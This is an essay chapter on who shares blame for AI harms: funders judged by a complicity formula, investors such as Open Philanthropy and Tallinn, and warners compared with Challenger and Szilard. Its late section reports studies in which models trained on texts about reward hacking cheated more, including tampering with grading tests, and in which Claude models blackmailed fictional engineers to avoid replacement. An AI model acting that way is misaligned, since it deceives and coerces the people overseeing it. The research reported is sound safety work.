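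Lab A's only security engineer had a better reason to stay than most of her colleagues, because the lab would have had no security engineer if she had resigned in protest. This justified her staying as long as she used her position to insist on the check.

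## Whether those who fund AI development share the blame

Lab A's engineers could have refused to run a dangerous test. Nobody gave its funders that choice, but they paid for the computers and salaries that made the test possible. If the funders share the blame for the outage, it is because they helped other people do wrong, which philosophers call complicity.

### Helping with a wrong and committing it together

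Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin had hard cases from aid work in mind when they developed a theory of complicity. In one case, aid organisations worked in camps for Rwandan refugees that were controlled by men who had carried out the genocide.

The précis *On complicity and compromise* (2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. People who commit a wrong together are co-principals, and each is fully responsible for the outcome. The lookout and the getaway driver are bank robbers just as much as the gang members with guns. A man who sells the gang a car, knowing what it is for, is complicit. Someone who forgives the robbers years later, with no effect on any robbery, is neither complicit nor a co-principal.

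An investor who helped Lab A's managers plan a schedule with no time for the check would be a co-principal. One who only funded the lab, knowing that it skipped checks, would be complicit.

Kutz's theory of complicity requires a shared project. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, hold that knowingly contributing to someone's wrongdoing is enough, even if you don't share the wrongdoer's purpose. On this view, funders can be complicit even though hardly any of them want an AI system to hurt people, and investors can't use the common defence that they only wanted a return.

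### A formula for complicity

Lepora and Goodin make the blame for an act of complicity depend on four things. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, gives the formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

The book doesn't fix a range for every factor, but the arithmetic is easier to follow if each runs from 0 to 1.

- **Responsibility** is how freely the person acted, and how far they knew that they were contributing and that it was wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint gets 0.
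- **Badness** is how bad the main wrong is.
- **Contribution** is how much the person's help mattered. It is higher if the wrong could not have happened without the help, if the help came close to the wrong in the chain of causes, and if nobody could reverse it.
- **Shared purpose** is how far the person wanted what the wrongdoer wanted.

Lab A's funders include the early donor whose $10 million kept it from closing. They also include a cloud-computing company that invested $4 billion two years before the outage. The company pressed for an early release, and its observer at board meetings heard that the test team was skipping checks. A nurse also funds Lab A through her pension, which is in an index fund that buys a small piece of every large listed company.

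| Funder | Responsibility | Badness | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early donor | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Cloud company | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.36 |
| Nurse | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.000025 |

The numbers are illustrative, and someone else could reasonably choose different ones. Badness is the same for all three because they contributed to the same wrong. The donor's money was essential, but the donor had little reason to expect that a small research charity would one day train hacking agents. The cloud company shared some of the team's purpose because it wanted the speed that led the team to skip the check.

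If the donor had instead given the ten million dollars last year, after reading the university researcher's warning, responsibility might rise to 0.7. But the money would have made little difference to a rich lab, so contribution might fall to 0.02 and blame to 0.007. The funders who make the most difference are usually the early ones, who have the least information about what the company will become.

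### Paying for a risk

The killers in the refugee camps had already done wrong, but someone who funds AI usually pays for something that may never hurt anyone, so it isn't obvious what number to assign to badness.

Badness should measure how wrong it was to take the risk. If it measured only the harm that happened, Lab B's investors would score zero for paying for the same skipped check. Another option is to multiply badness by the probability of harm. With a one-in-a-hundred chance of a fatal outage, badness drops from 0.5 to 0.005, and the first part of the cloud company's score drops from 0.2 to 0.002. That discount makes sense for someone deciding whether to invest, but it understates blame, as it did for the murderer who might have missed. A smaller risk is less wrong to take, though not in strict proportion, and if the risk was justified, there is no wrong to be complicit in.

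The scale also works poorly when the possible harms differ enormously. If badness were proportional to deaths and human extinction counted as 1, four deaths would count as 0.0000000005. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing people who helped with the same wrong than for comparing a hospital outage with human extinction.

### Supporters who contribute nothing

Under Lepora and Goodin's formula, a man who badly wants Lab A to win, whatever the consequences, but has contributed nothing to it gets no blame. The second half of the formula, responsibility times shared purpose, might seem to apply to him because it has no separate term for contribution. But by "responsibility" they mean responsibility for a *contributory* act, so without such an act, responsibility is 0 and so is the score.

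But suppose the man buys one share, fully aware of what the lab is doing. His responsibility might be 0.8 and his shared purpose 1, so he scores at least 0.8, more than twice the score of the company that invested $4 billion. The second half also omits badness, so sharing a pickpocket's purpose counts as much as sharing a mass murderer's. It is better to keep the two halves separate, because the first measures a funder's part in the wrong and the second measures an attitude. That attitude may deserve criticism, but it does not make one share a large contribution.

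### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy thought the money itself would probably do good, but it recommended the grant mainly for the partnership. It reasoned that if transformative AI came within twenty years, a leading developer would have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk.

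Open Philanthropy can't plead ignorance of AI's dangers, because concern about them was its reason for funding OpenAI. It could instead argue that the funding was justified. Lepora and Goodin allow for this argument, since their formula measures only the blame that counts against an act before anyone weighs its benefits. They think contributing to a wrong can be right if it is the only way to achieve some greater good, but that people who do this should still admit they contributed.

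The justification depends on what the board seat achieved. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, and whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk. Those were the right questions, but outsiders can't easily check the answers because much of a director's work is confidential. A funder who cites influence as a justification should give the public some evidence of it. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them, Dario Amodei. Disclosing the ties was better than hiding them, but he still had personal reasons to think well of OpenAI.

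A funder's influence can also fade as a company finds richer backers. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI by 2024, according to Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. That was more than four hundred times the grant. OpenAI's board, which Karnofsky had left by then, dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them despite having no seat on the board, and Altman was back within five days. A funder who wants a board seat to reduce harm should therefore ask whether the board could win a dispute with the people who supply the computers.

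Open Philanthropy's gamble was defensible given what it knew in 2017. It was better placed than most funders to press for safety, and it explained its reasons publicly. But it knowingly strengthened a leading AI company, so it bears more responsibility for what followed than a donor who had never thought about the danger.

### The investors who worried about a race

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has both warned about AI and funded it. He has called AI by far the biggest risk of the century, and he led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers, lists the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt among the other investors. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who was later convicted of fraud, led the next round, of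 $580 million.

Tallinn saw the problem when he invested. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he said that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation". He did not take a board seat.

In Salon, the philosopher and historian Émile Torres makes the harshest case against such investors. Torres argues that people who fear AI have done more than anyone to speed it up, and compares them to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be made captain. Torres thinks there would probably be no AI race without them. That goes too far, because large technology companies had plenty of other reasons to build AI, but Tallinn could still have contributed to the race. He also invested in DeepMind in 2011, and in 2023 he signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

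Tallinn's best defence is that a careful new company could lower the total risk. That depends on whether its greater safety outweighs the risk added by another lab joining the race. The argument that someone else would have funded the company is weaker for him than for later investors, since a new company's first backers are usually the hardest to replace. A worried investor may also plan to spend the profits on safety research. This could help justify the investment if the research reduces the danger by more than the investment increases it, but the investor profits most if the company grows fast.

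### Technology companies and Gulf states

The largest corporate investors are more like the cloud company in the hospital case. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports projected stakes that would together give the two companies more than a quarter of Anthropic after its public offering. They generally can't vote their shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of these non-voting shares as mainly strategic business partners.

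Business partners can influence a lab without votes. A company that rents computers to a lab could refuse to host tests of hacking agents until an outsider had checked the network. Lab A couldn't ignore that refusal, though it could easily ignore a letter from the retired teacher. So lacking votes doesn't excuse a large supplier that knows about unsafe tests and keeps supplying the lab. But Google builds AI too, so if it demanded that a rival slow down, it might be trying to protect the public or just its own products.

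Money from authoritarian governments raises a different worry. In July 2025 WIRED obtained a message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would "enrich dictators". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he wrote that he was "not thrilled about it", but that it was hard to run a company on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. In September Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round.

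A state that invests in an AI builder may be complicit in the risks the builder takes, but the builder may also be complicit in what the state does with its profits. An investor's influence can do harm too, for example if a government expects access to powerful systems in return for further investment. Amodei knew the downside of taking the money, which under the formula makes Anthropic more responsible for its contribution. He would have to show that the money achieved something good enough to outweigh that downside.

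### Buying shares in Anthropic

Anthropic's public offering closed on 20 November 2026, the day after trading began. According to Anthropic (2026), investors paid $93.5 billion for shares at $83 each, including extra shares the banks had an option to buy. About $91.6 billion went to the company and about $2 billion to existing shareholders who sold. Seven technology companies, among them Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

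Buying shares in Anthropic's offering is a clearer case of funding AI development than buying them later on the stock exchange. Buyers in the offering gave money to Anthropic, while later buyers pay another investor and Anthropic gets nothing directly. Later buyers help only a little, by supporting the share price, which makes it easier for the company to raise more money and to pay staff in shares.

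Buying shares can still be a tiny contribution. Forty shares cost $3,320, about one part in 28 million of what Anthropic received. As with Glover's bandits, a tiny part still counts, but a small buyer deserves little blame for it. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the filing warned buyers of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so a professional investor who read that and put in a billion dollars can't claim the risks were a surprise.

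The new shareholders have almost no formal power. The seven founders' company holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". If the founders failed to agree, their share would follow the public vote, and public shareholders could decide the outcome. This arrangement prevents shareholders from forcing Anthropic either to be more careful or to put profit ahead of safety.

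### Causing, contributing and being linked

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, can help determine what funders should do even if they deserve little blame. The principles distinguish three ways a business can be involved in harm.

| Involvement | Example | What the business should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Lab A runs the unchecked test | Stop, and help repair the harm |
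| It contributes to the harm | The cloud company presses for speed although it knows about the skipped checks | Stop contributing, press the lab to change, and help repair the harm |
| Its business relationships link it directly to the harm | The index fund owns shares in Lab A | Use whatever influence it has to prevent or reduce the harm |

A business that is only linked to a harm does not have to repair it, but it must still act. If it has too little influence, it should try to gain more, for instance by joining with other investors. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship. The principles apply to businesses, so these duties fall on the company that manages the index fund and not on the nurse.

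An investor's position can shift between being linked to a harm and contributing to it. John Ruggie, who wrote the principles, argued in 2017 that a bank's position depends on how far it enabled or encouraged the harm, what it knew or should have known, and how seriously it tried to prevent it. An index fund that learned of Lab A's skipped checks and did nothing for years would move closer to contributing. This fits Lepora and Goodin's view that knowledge makes a contributor more to blame, but under the principles the investor is also responsible for acting before anyone gets hurt.

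### How Norway's fund decides what not to own

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, has had to apply ideas like these. On 25 August 2025 it announced that it had excluded six companies because of an "unacceptable risk" that they contributed to serious violations of people's rights in war and conflict (Xinhua, *Norway fund excludes six companies after ethics review in West Bank, Gaza*, 2025). One was Caterpillar, the American maker of bulldozers. The other five were themselves funders, Israeli banks that had financed building in West Bank settlements.

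The fund's test suits AI well because a company can fail it by posing an unacceptable risk, without proof that it has already done harm. The test can also cover fairly indirect contributions to harm. Earlier that year the fund had dropped Paz, an Israeli petrol company. Daily Sabah's *Norway's wealth fund excludes second Israeli firm since Gaza war* reports that the fund's ethics council reasoned that Paz helped perpetuate the settlements by supplying them with fuel. For AI, an equivalent rule might exclude any company that ran hacking agents without letting outsiders inspect its test networks.

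Norway has since made the precedent less secure. The Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025* explains that, under interim rules, the council shares information about companies but no longer advises the fund to exclude them. Ministers had worried that the old rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies, which pay for much of the world's AI. Norway's trade union confederation, LO (2026), reports that the finance minister has said the new framework, due in 2027, will be based on the UN principles.

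On 15 October 2026, a Norwegian state commission proposed letting the country's oil fund invest in some makers of nuclear weapons. The leader of the Labour Party's youth wing objected that "We can't rely on earning money at the risk of wiping out humanity" (News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026). The finance minister replied to such objections that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear weapons for its defence. The government has yet to decide. Investors in AI face much the same disagreement about whether a dangerous technology is safer in friendly hands.

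### Keeping the shares or selling them

When the fund sells a company's shares, another investor buys them. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2021) estimates that such selling has had too little effect on companies' cost of raising money to change what they do. Selling ends the owner's involvement and can send a public signal, but the company keeps the money it has already raised. Refusing to buy *new* shares does more, because the company then raises less unless another investor steps in.

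Investors can sometimes do more by keeping their shares and pressing for change than by selling. In *Active Ownership* (2015), Elroy Dimson and two colleagues studied a large investor that privately pressed 613 American companies on environmental, social and governance matters. They found that about 18% of its attempts succeeded. In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued that shareholders who care even slightly about social harm can do more by voting than by selling. Their argument depends on shareholders being able to win a vote, which Anthropic's public shareholders normally can't do.

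A large investor in an ordinary company usually has a good reason to stay and complain, and so does a supplier that the company can't easily replace. A small shareholder in Anthropic has little to gain by either staying or selling, so a wish to influence the company would be a poor excuse for keeping the shares. Even a powerful owner needs a point at which it will leave, because otherwise the company can hear its complaints without acting on them. Before the outage, Lab A's cloud company could have demanded an outside inspection of the test network by a fixed date and withheld the next instalment until the inspection took place.

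## What warners are responsible for

The university researcher who warned about escaping agents was right, but four patients still died. Speaking up doesn't always fulfill a warner's duty or free her from blame, because a warning can be too weak to help anyone, and a few warnings do harm.

### When a warning is enough

In August 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley that he was going to kill a young woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody told the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and two months later the patient killed her. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that therapists in this position have a duty to warn. The court reheard the case in 1976 and changed the duty to one of taking reasonable care to *protect* the intended victim, which a warning may or may not satisfy.

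The second ruling is the better guide to morality too. The point of a warning is to prevent harm, so a warning is enough only if the warner couldn't reasonably do something more effective. The researcher had no authority over Lab A, and speaking out was most of what she could do. But the leader of the test team could have refused to start the test. If he had emailed his manager that the network might be open and then started the test anyway, the email would not have fulfilled his duty.

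A warning counts only if it reaches people who can act on it. The psychologist's warning reached the police but not the person in danger. A warning must also be specific enough for its recipients to know what to do, and honest about how sure the warner is. A warner who claims certainty to get attention makes people less willing to trust the next warner. The researcher's article was honest, but newspaper readers couldn't seal Lab A's network. She should also have written to the labs to tell them which connections to check.

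### The engineer who opposed the Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of each booster, and Boisjoly had seen hot gas get past them on earlier flights. In July 1985 he wrote to Thiokol's head of engineering that failing to fix the problem could lead to a catastrophe and loss of human life.

On 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast before the launch of *Challenger*, Boisjoly and his colleagues at Thiokol told NASA managers by telephone that the cold would stiffen the O-rings. They recommended not launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. The NASA managers objected strongly. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Boisjoly and a colleague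 tried once more to persuade them, using photographs of soot that had blown past the rings, and gave up when nobody responded. Thiokol's managers then approved the launch. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

Boisjoly's warning passes all three tests. He told people who could stop the launch, he named the part and the temperature, and he admitted what he didn't know. He later testified that when people on the call asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night the engineers had to show that it was unsafe. Boisjoly's honesty counted against him because the managers treated the lack of proof as a reason to go ahead.

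Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers could have stopped the Challenger launch if they had drawn a proper graph of O-ring damage against temperature. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in 2002 that Tufte had misunderstood their argument and the data they had. Even if Tufte is right about the graph, the engineers had only a few hours to prepare, which is a good excuse for a poor graph.

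A harder question is whether Boisjoly should have bypassed the managers and taken the objections higher. The presidential commission on the accident found that the senior NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the engineers' objections. But Boisjoly had just heard NASA managers discuss those objections on the telephone, so he had good reason to think that NASA knew about them. The managers who didn't pass the objections on are to blame for the senior officials not hearing them.

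Jacob Coxon reached far more people with his resignation post in September 2026 than Boisjoly did, but he told them much less. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon identified no project to shut down, released no emails and suggested no law. But he was appealing mainly to other AI researchers, who already know the details and can refuse to work. Forlini conceded that a post without much detail might make it easier for others to speak. The post was adequate as advice to colleagues, but as a warning to the public it needed to include at least one thing that a reader or a legislator could do.

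### When a warning starts a race

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August. They warned that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. They asked the government to secure uranium and speed up research. Roosevelt set up a committee with an initial budget of $6,000.

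The letter was therefore both a warning and a proposal to build. It is uncertain how much the letter hastened the bomb, because the American project moved slowly until 1941, when British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible. Germany never came close to building one, and the United States killed people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki with the weapon Szilard had wanted as protection against Hitler. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. He had a good excuse for signing, because he couldn't have known that in 1939.

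Szilard also tried to slow Germany down by keeping research secret. In 1940 he persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists relied on a faulty measurement of their own and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. A warner's choice of whom to tell may matter as much as the choice of whether to speak.

Warnings about AI may have set off a similar race. Émile Torres's evidence for this in Salon is mostly about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2006 co-founded the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on superhuman AI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke there in 2010. Hassabis then asked the investor Peter Thiel, who had also co-founded the summit, to back their new company, DeepMind, and Thiel invested $1.85 million. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in human-level AI, helped DeepMind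 get funding and been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI".

Fear played a part in OpenAI's founding. In a May 2015 email that later came out in a lawsuit, Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI with the stated aim of putting safety first, and Yudkowsky's writing had convinced Jaan Tallinn, their first big investor, that AI was dangerous.

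There are several reasons to discount this evidence:

- Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, as Torres admits.
- Yudkowsky had been an enthusiast before he was a warner. A mailing list that he started in 2001 advertised "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", and some of his influence on AI's founders may date from those years.
- The main technical advances came from elsewhere. Researchers in Toronto showed in 2012 how well large neural networks could recognise images, and Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017.

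The journalist Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* (2025) that neither Google nor the Chinese companies invested heavily in huge language models until OpenAI's ChatGPT had succeeded. If she is right, the fears about AI that helped to create OpenAI probably made today's systems arrive sooner, though nobody can say by how much.

Early warners deserve little blame for that. In 2006 few people could have predicted that a conference about the dangers of superintelligence would help finance an attempt to build it, and the founders decided for themselves what to do with the idea. Warners who write now have less excuse, because they know what happened. Telling a government that superintelligence could kill everyone and that whoever builds it first will rule the world gives it a reason to race. The forum discussion *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* raises this worry about *Situational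 Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to stay ahead of China. Warners who want a slowdown should describe the danger without promoting the rewards of building superintelligence first, and say what they want people to do instead of racing.

### The firebombing and the dispute about "doomers"

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, at OpenAI's headquarters. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that federal officials allege he was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document about humanity's "impending extinction" and a plan to kill Altman. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. At a hearing in July, the judge set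 a date for the preliminary hearing and new details emerged about Moreno-Gama's mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

Other threats followed. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, The Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby on 15 April and told a guard that one of its executives was "going to be killed". Another man, who had applied for a job there under a false name, allegedly threatened to skin employees' children. Some of the anger is not about extinction. Days before the firebombing, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and the councillor found a note under his doormat reading "No data centers".

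Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some of the talk about AI was irresponsible and had consequences. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* replied that AI executives, including Altman, had spread the same warnings for years. Combs's (2026) *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* reports that experts have also blamed the industry's enthusiasts, because talk of unstoppable disruption may make people desperate.

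People disagree even about the suspect's ties to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development. Garry's List's *From AI doomerism to Molotov cocktail* says that he held six "community roles" there. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he had no role, attended no events and posted 34 messages on its public Discord server in two years. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one that was ambiguous. Both accounts could be accurate, since Discord also uses "role" for a label on a user's profile. Fortune (2026) reports that one of his posts read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," which a campaigner could also write before a petition drive.

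GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. But this association doesn't show that warnings cause violence, because frustrated people may be more likely both to fear technology and to support political violence.

### When someone else's choice breaks the chain

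In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that another person's free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the causal chain between an earlier act and a later harm. If a shop sells a man a kitchen knife and he later decides to stab someone, he, not the shop, caused the injury. On this view, a person who reads about extinction and chooses to throw a firebomb is the only cause of the fire. An act by a reader too ill to choose freely wouldn't break the chain in the same way, but a writer with a million readers can seldom foresee such an act.

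A person can remain responsible even when someone else's choice breaks the causal chain, as Stringer did when he set Omar on Mouzone. A speaker's responsibility depends on what they meant to bring about, what they could foresee, and whether they had a good enough reason to speak. In John Stuart Mill's classic example from *On Liberty* (1859), a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish someone who says it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. American law draws a similar line. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

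A warner would therefore share the blame for an attack in any of these cases:

- The warner wanted it, or urged it on.
- The warner published an executive's address, or otherwise picked out a target, for an audience that was already talking about violence.
- The warner knew that a particular follower was planning an attack and did nothing.

Merely saying that AI might kill everyone does none of this. The claim is important and may well be true, and Altman and Amodei have made it too. If the chance that some reader will turn violent were enough to forbid the warning, we would also have to forbid reports of war crimes and poisoned rivers.

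Even so, warners should take some care when making a claim with stakes this high. A reader who believes that a few executives are about to kill his family may think that violence would be self-defence. Warners should explain why it wouldn't be. Killing an executive would be murder, it wouldn't stop a race that several companies are running, and it would discredit those trying to stop the race lawfully. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told The Washington Post that he doesn't blame the safety community for the attack but that preventing radicalisation must be "an active, ongoing effort". PauseAI argues that peaceful campaigns give frightened people something useful to do, and that the alternative is desperate individuals acting alone. That is plausible, although it would be hard to measure how many attacks such campaigns prevent.

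### Lives lost to delay

A warning that succeeds in slowing AI may also lead to deaths. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". He argues that AI will speed up medicine and make roads safer, so each year of delay means deaths that faster progress would have prevented. In his view, whoever causes the delay is responsible for those deaths.

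Mistaken or exaggerated warnings do kill people, so the charge of "murder" against warners deserves an answer, though the word is wrong because warners don't aim at anyone's death. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimated that Germany's phase-out of nuclear power after the Fukushima accident caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because the coal plants that replaced the reactors polluted the air. But warnings can also prevent harm. Frances Kelsey delayed the sale of thalidomide in the United States in 1960 because she doubted the evidence that it was safe. In other countries, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

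Andreessen counts the deaths that delay would cause but leaves out those it might prevent. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent half of these deaths, so that a year's delay causes 30 million. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay prevents as many deaths as it causes if it lowers the chance of human extinction by just under 0.4 percentage points. If it lowers the chance from 10% to 9%, it prevents 82 million deaths on average, nearly three times as many as it causes. If companies elsewhere carry on and nobody uses the year to make AI safer, the delay prevents none, and Andreessen is right that it only does harm.

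His standard also exposes builders to heavy blame. If people are answerable for every death that their choices make more likely, a company that knowingly ran a 10% risk of extinction would be answerable for 820 million expected deaths.

A warner's blame for the harm caused by delay depends partly on what the warning covers. A campaign against superintelligence can exempt programs that read X-rays. A warner who frightens people away from all AI, without checking whether the danger comes from such programs, is negligent toward the patients who would have benefited from them.

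### Whether stories of hostile AI make AI hostile

Language models learn by predicting large amounts of text. If much of that text describes AI systems that lie and fight to survive, a model may learn that AIs behave this way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, and it would mean that warnings help cause the behavior they describe.

In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported a first test at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They trained models on invented documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by cheating on what the user wanted. The documents contained no examples of reward hacking. In their largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%. Documents describing a Claude that never cheats lowered the rate to 3.5%. Realistic further training removed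 the worst effects, such as tampering with the tests that graded the model's code, but some milder ones remained.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) went further and trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on text that differed only in what it contained about AI. They gave the models thousands of dilemmas, each with one acceptable option and one "misaligned" option that would help an AI deceive people, gain power or avoid shutdown. Some dilemmas matched the documents the researchers had added to the training text, and others were on topics those documents weren't written to cover.

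| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching dilemmas | Misaligned choices, other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories and articles about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories and articles about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI does seem to have made the models trained by Tice and colleagues behave worse. But adding millions of documents about misbehaving AI made them only slightly worse, and no worse on the other dilemmas. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model trained with the extra documents did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when a model has seen many examples of it. Their models were small and only picked answers to written questions, so the results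 may not apply to an agent acting freely on a network.

In tests, earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being replaced. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, Anthropic posted on X that the original source of this behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil". Its own researchers were more careful. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that gaps in Anthropic's safety training were largely responsible. In situations that training didn't cover, Claude fell back on expectations it had "most likely" picked up from science fiction. In one experiment, documents about Claude's intended values, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

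When a model learns harmful behavior from stories or warnings about dangerous AI, the company that trained it bears nearly all the responsibility, because it chose the text and had the means to fix the problem. A novelist whose book is one of millions in the training data has almost no control over the result. If warners stopped writing about dangerous AI, the public would lose the warnings, and models would still learn from fiction such as *The Terminator*. Warners bear more responsibility when they publish a detailed new method, such as a way for an AI to tell when people are monitoring its reasoning. The forum post *Consider keeping your threat models private* advises against publishing especially novel or catastrophic ideas, and someone who discovers one should tell the labs' security teams before making it public.

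### Why a successful warning looks like a false alarm

If all three labs had read the researcher's article and checked their networks, no agent would have escaped and no patients would have died. The columnist could then have written a second piece pointing out that the hospital disaster never happened. When people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the warning looks mistaken afterwards, which is known as the preparedness paradox.

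The year 2000 computer problem is the usual example. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and programmers found and fixed many real faults. When little went wrong on 1 January, many people decided that the problem had been a hoax. Some of the money was probably wasted, though, since Italy and South Korea had prepared much less than the United States and also had few serious failures.

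A quiet outcome is only weak evidence against a warning once people have taken precautions. Suppose the columnist gives the researcher an even chance of being right. If she is right, a year of unchecked testing has a 20% chance of causing an outage, and a year of checked testing has a 1% chance. If she is wrong, neither can cause one. A quiet year of unchecked testing should lower his confidence in her from 50% to about 44%, while a quiet year of checked testing should lower it only to 49.7%.

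Warners can abuse the paradox by taking credit for every year without a disaster. They should therefore say in advance what they expect to happen with and without precautions, and by when. People can then check those predictions against places that took no precautions, as with Italy, or against near misses. If Lab C's check had turned up an open connection, that would have been good evidence for the researcher's warning even though nothing escaped.

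### The warner who then builds

Elon Musk called AI "far more dangerous than nukes", and in early 2023 he signed the same pause letter as Tallinn. According to Salon, he announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. Do his warnings reduce his share of the blame for any harm xAI does, or increase it?

Builders are not less to blame just because their warnings were good. A doctor who campaigns against drunk driving deserves credit for the lives her campaign saved, but she is no less to blame for endangering people when she drives drunk. In the earlier comparison of four builders, the one who warned the public is less to blame than a silent rival who knew as much, but more to blame than one who honestly missed the danger.

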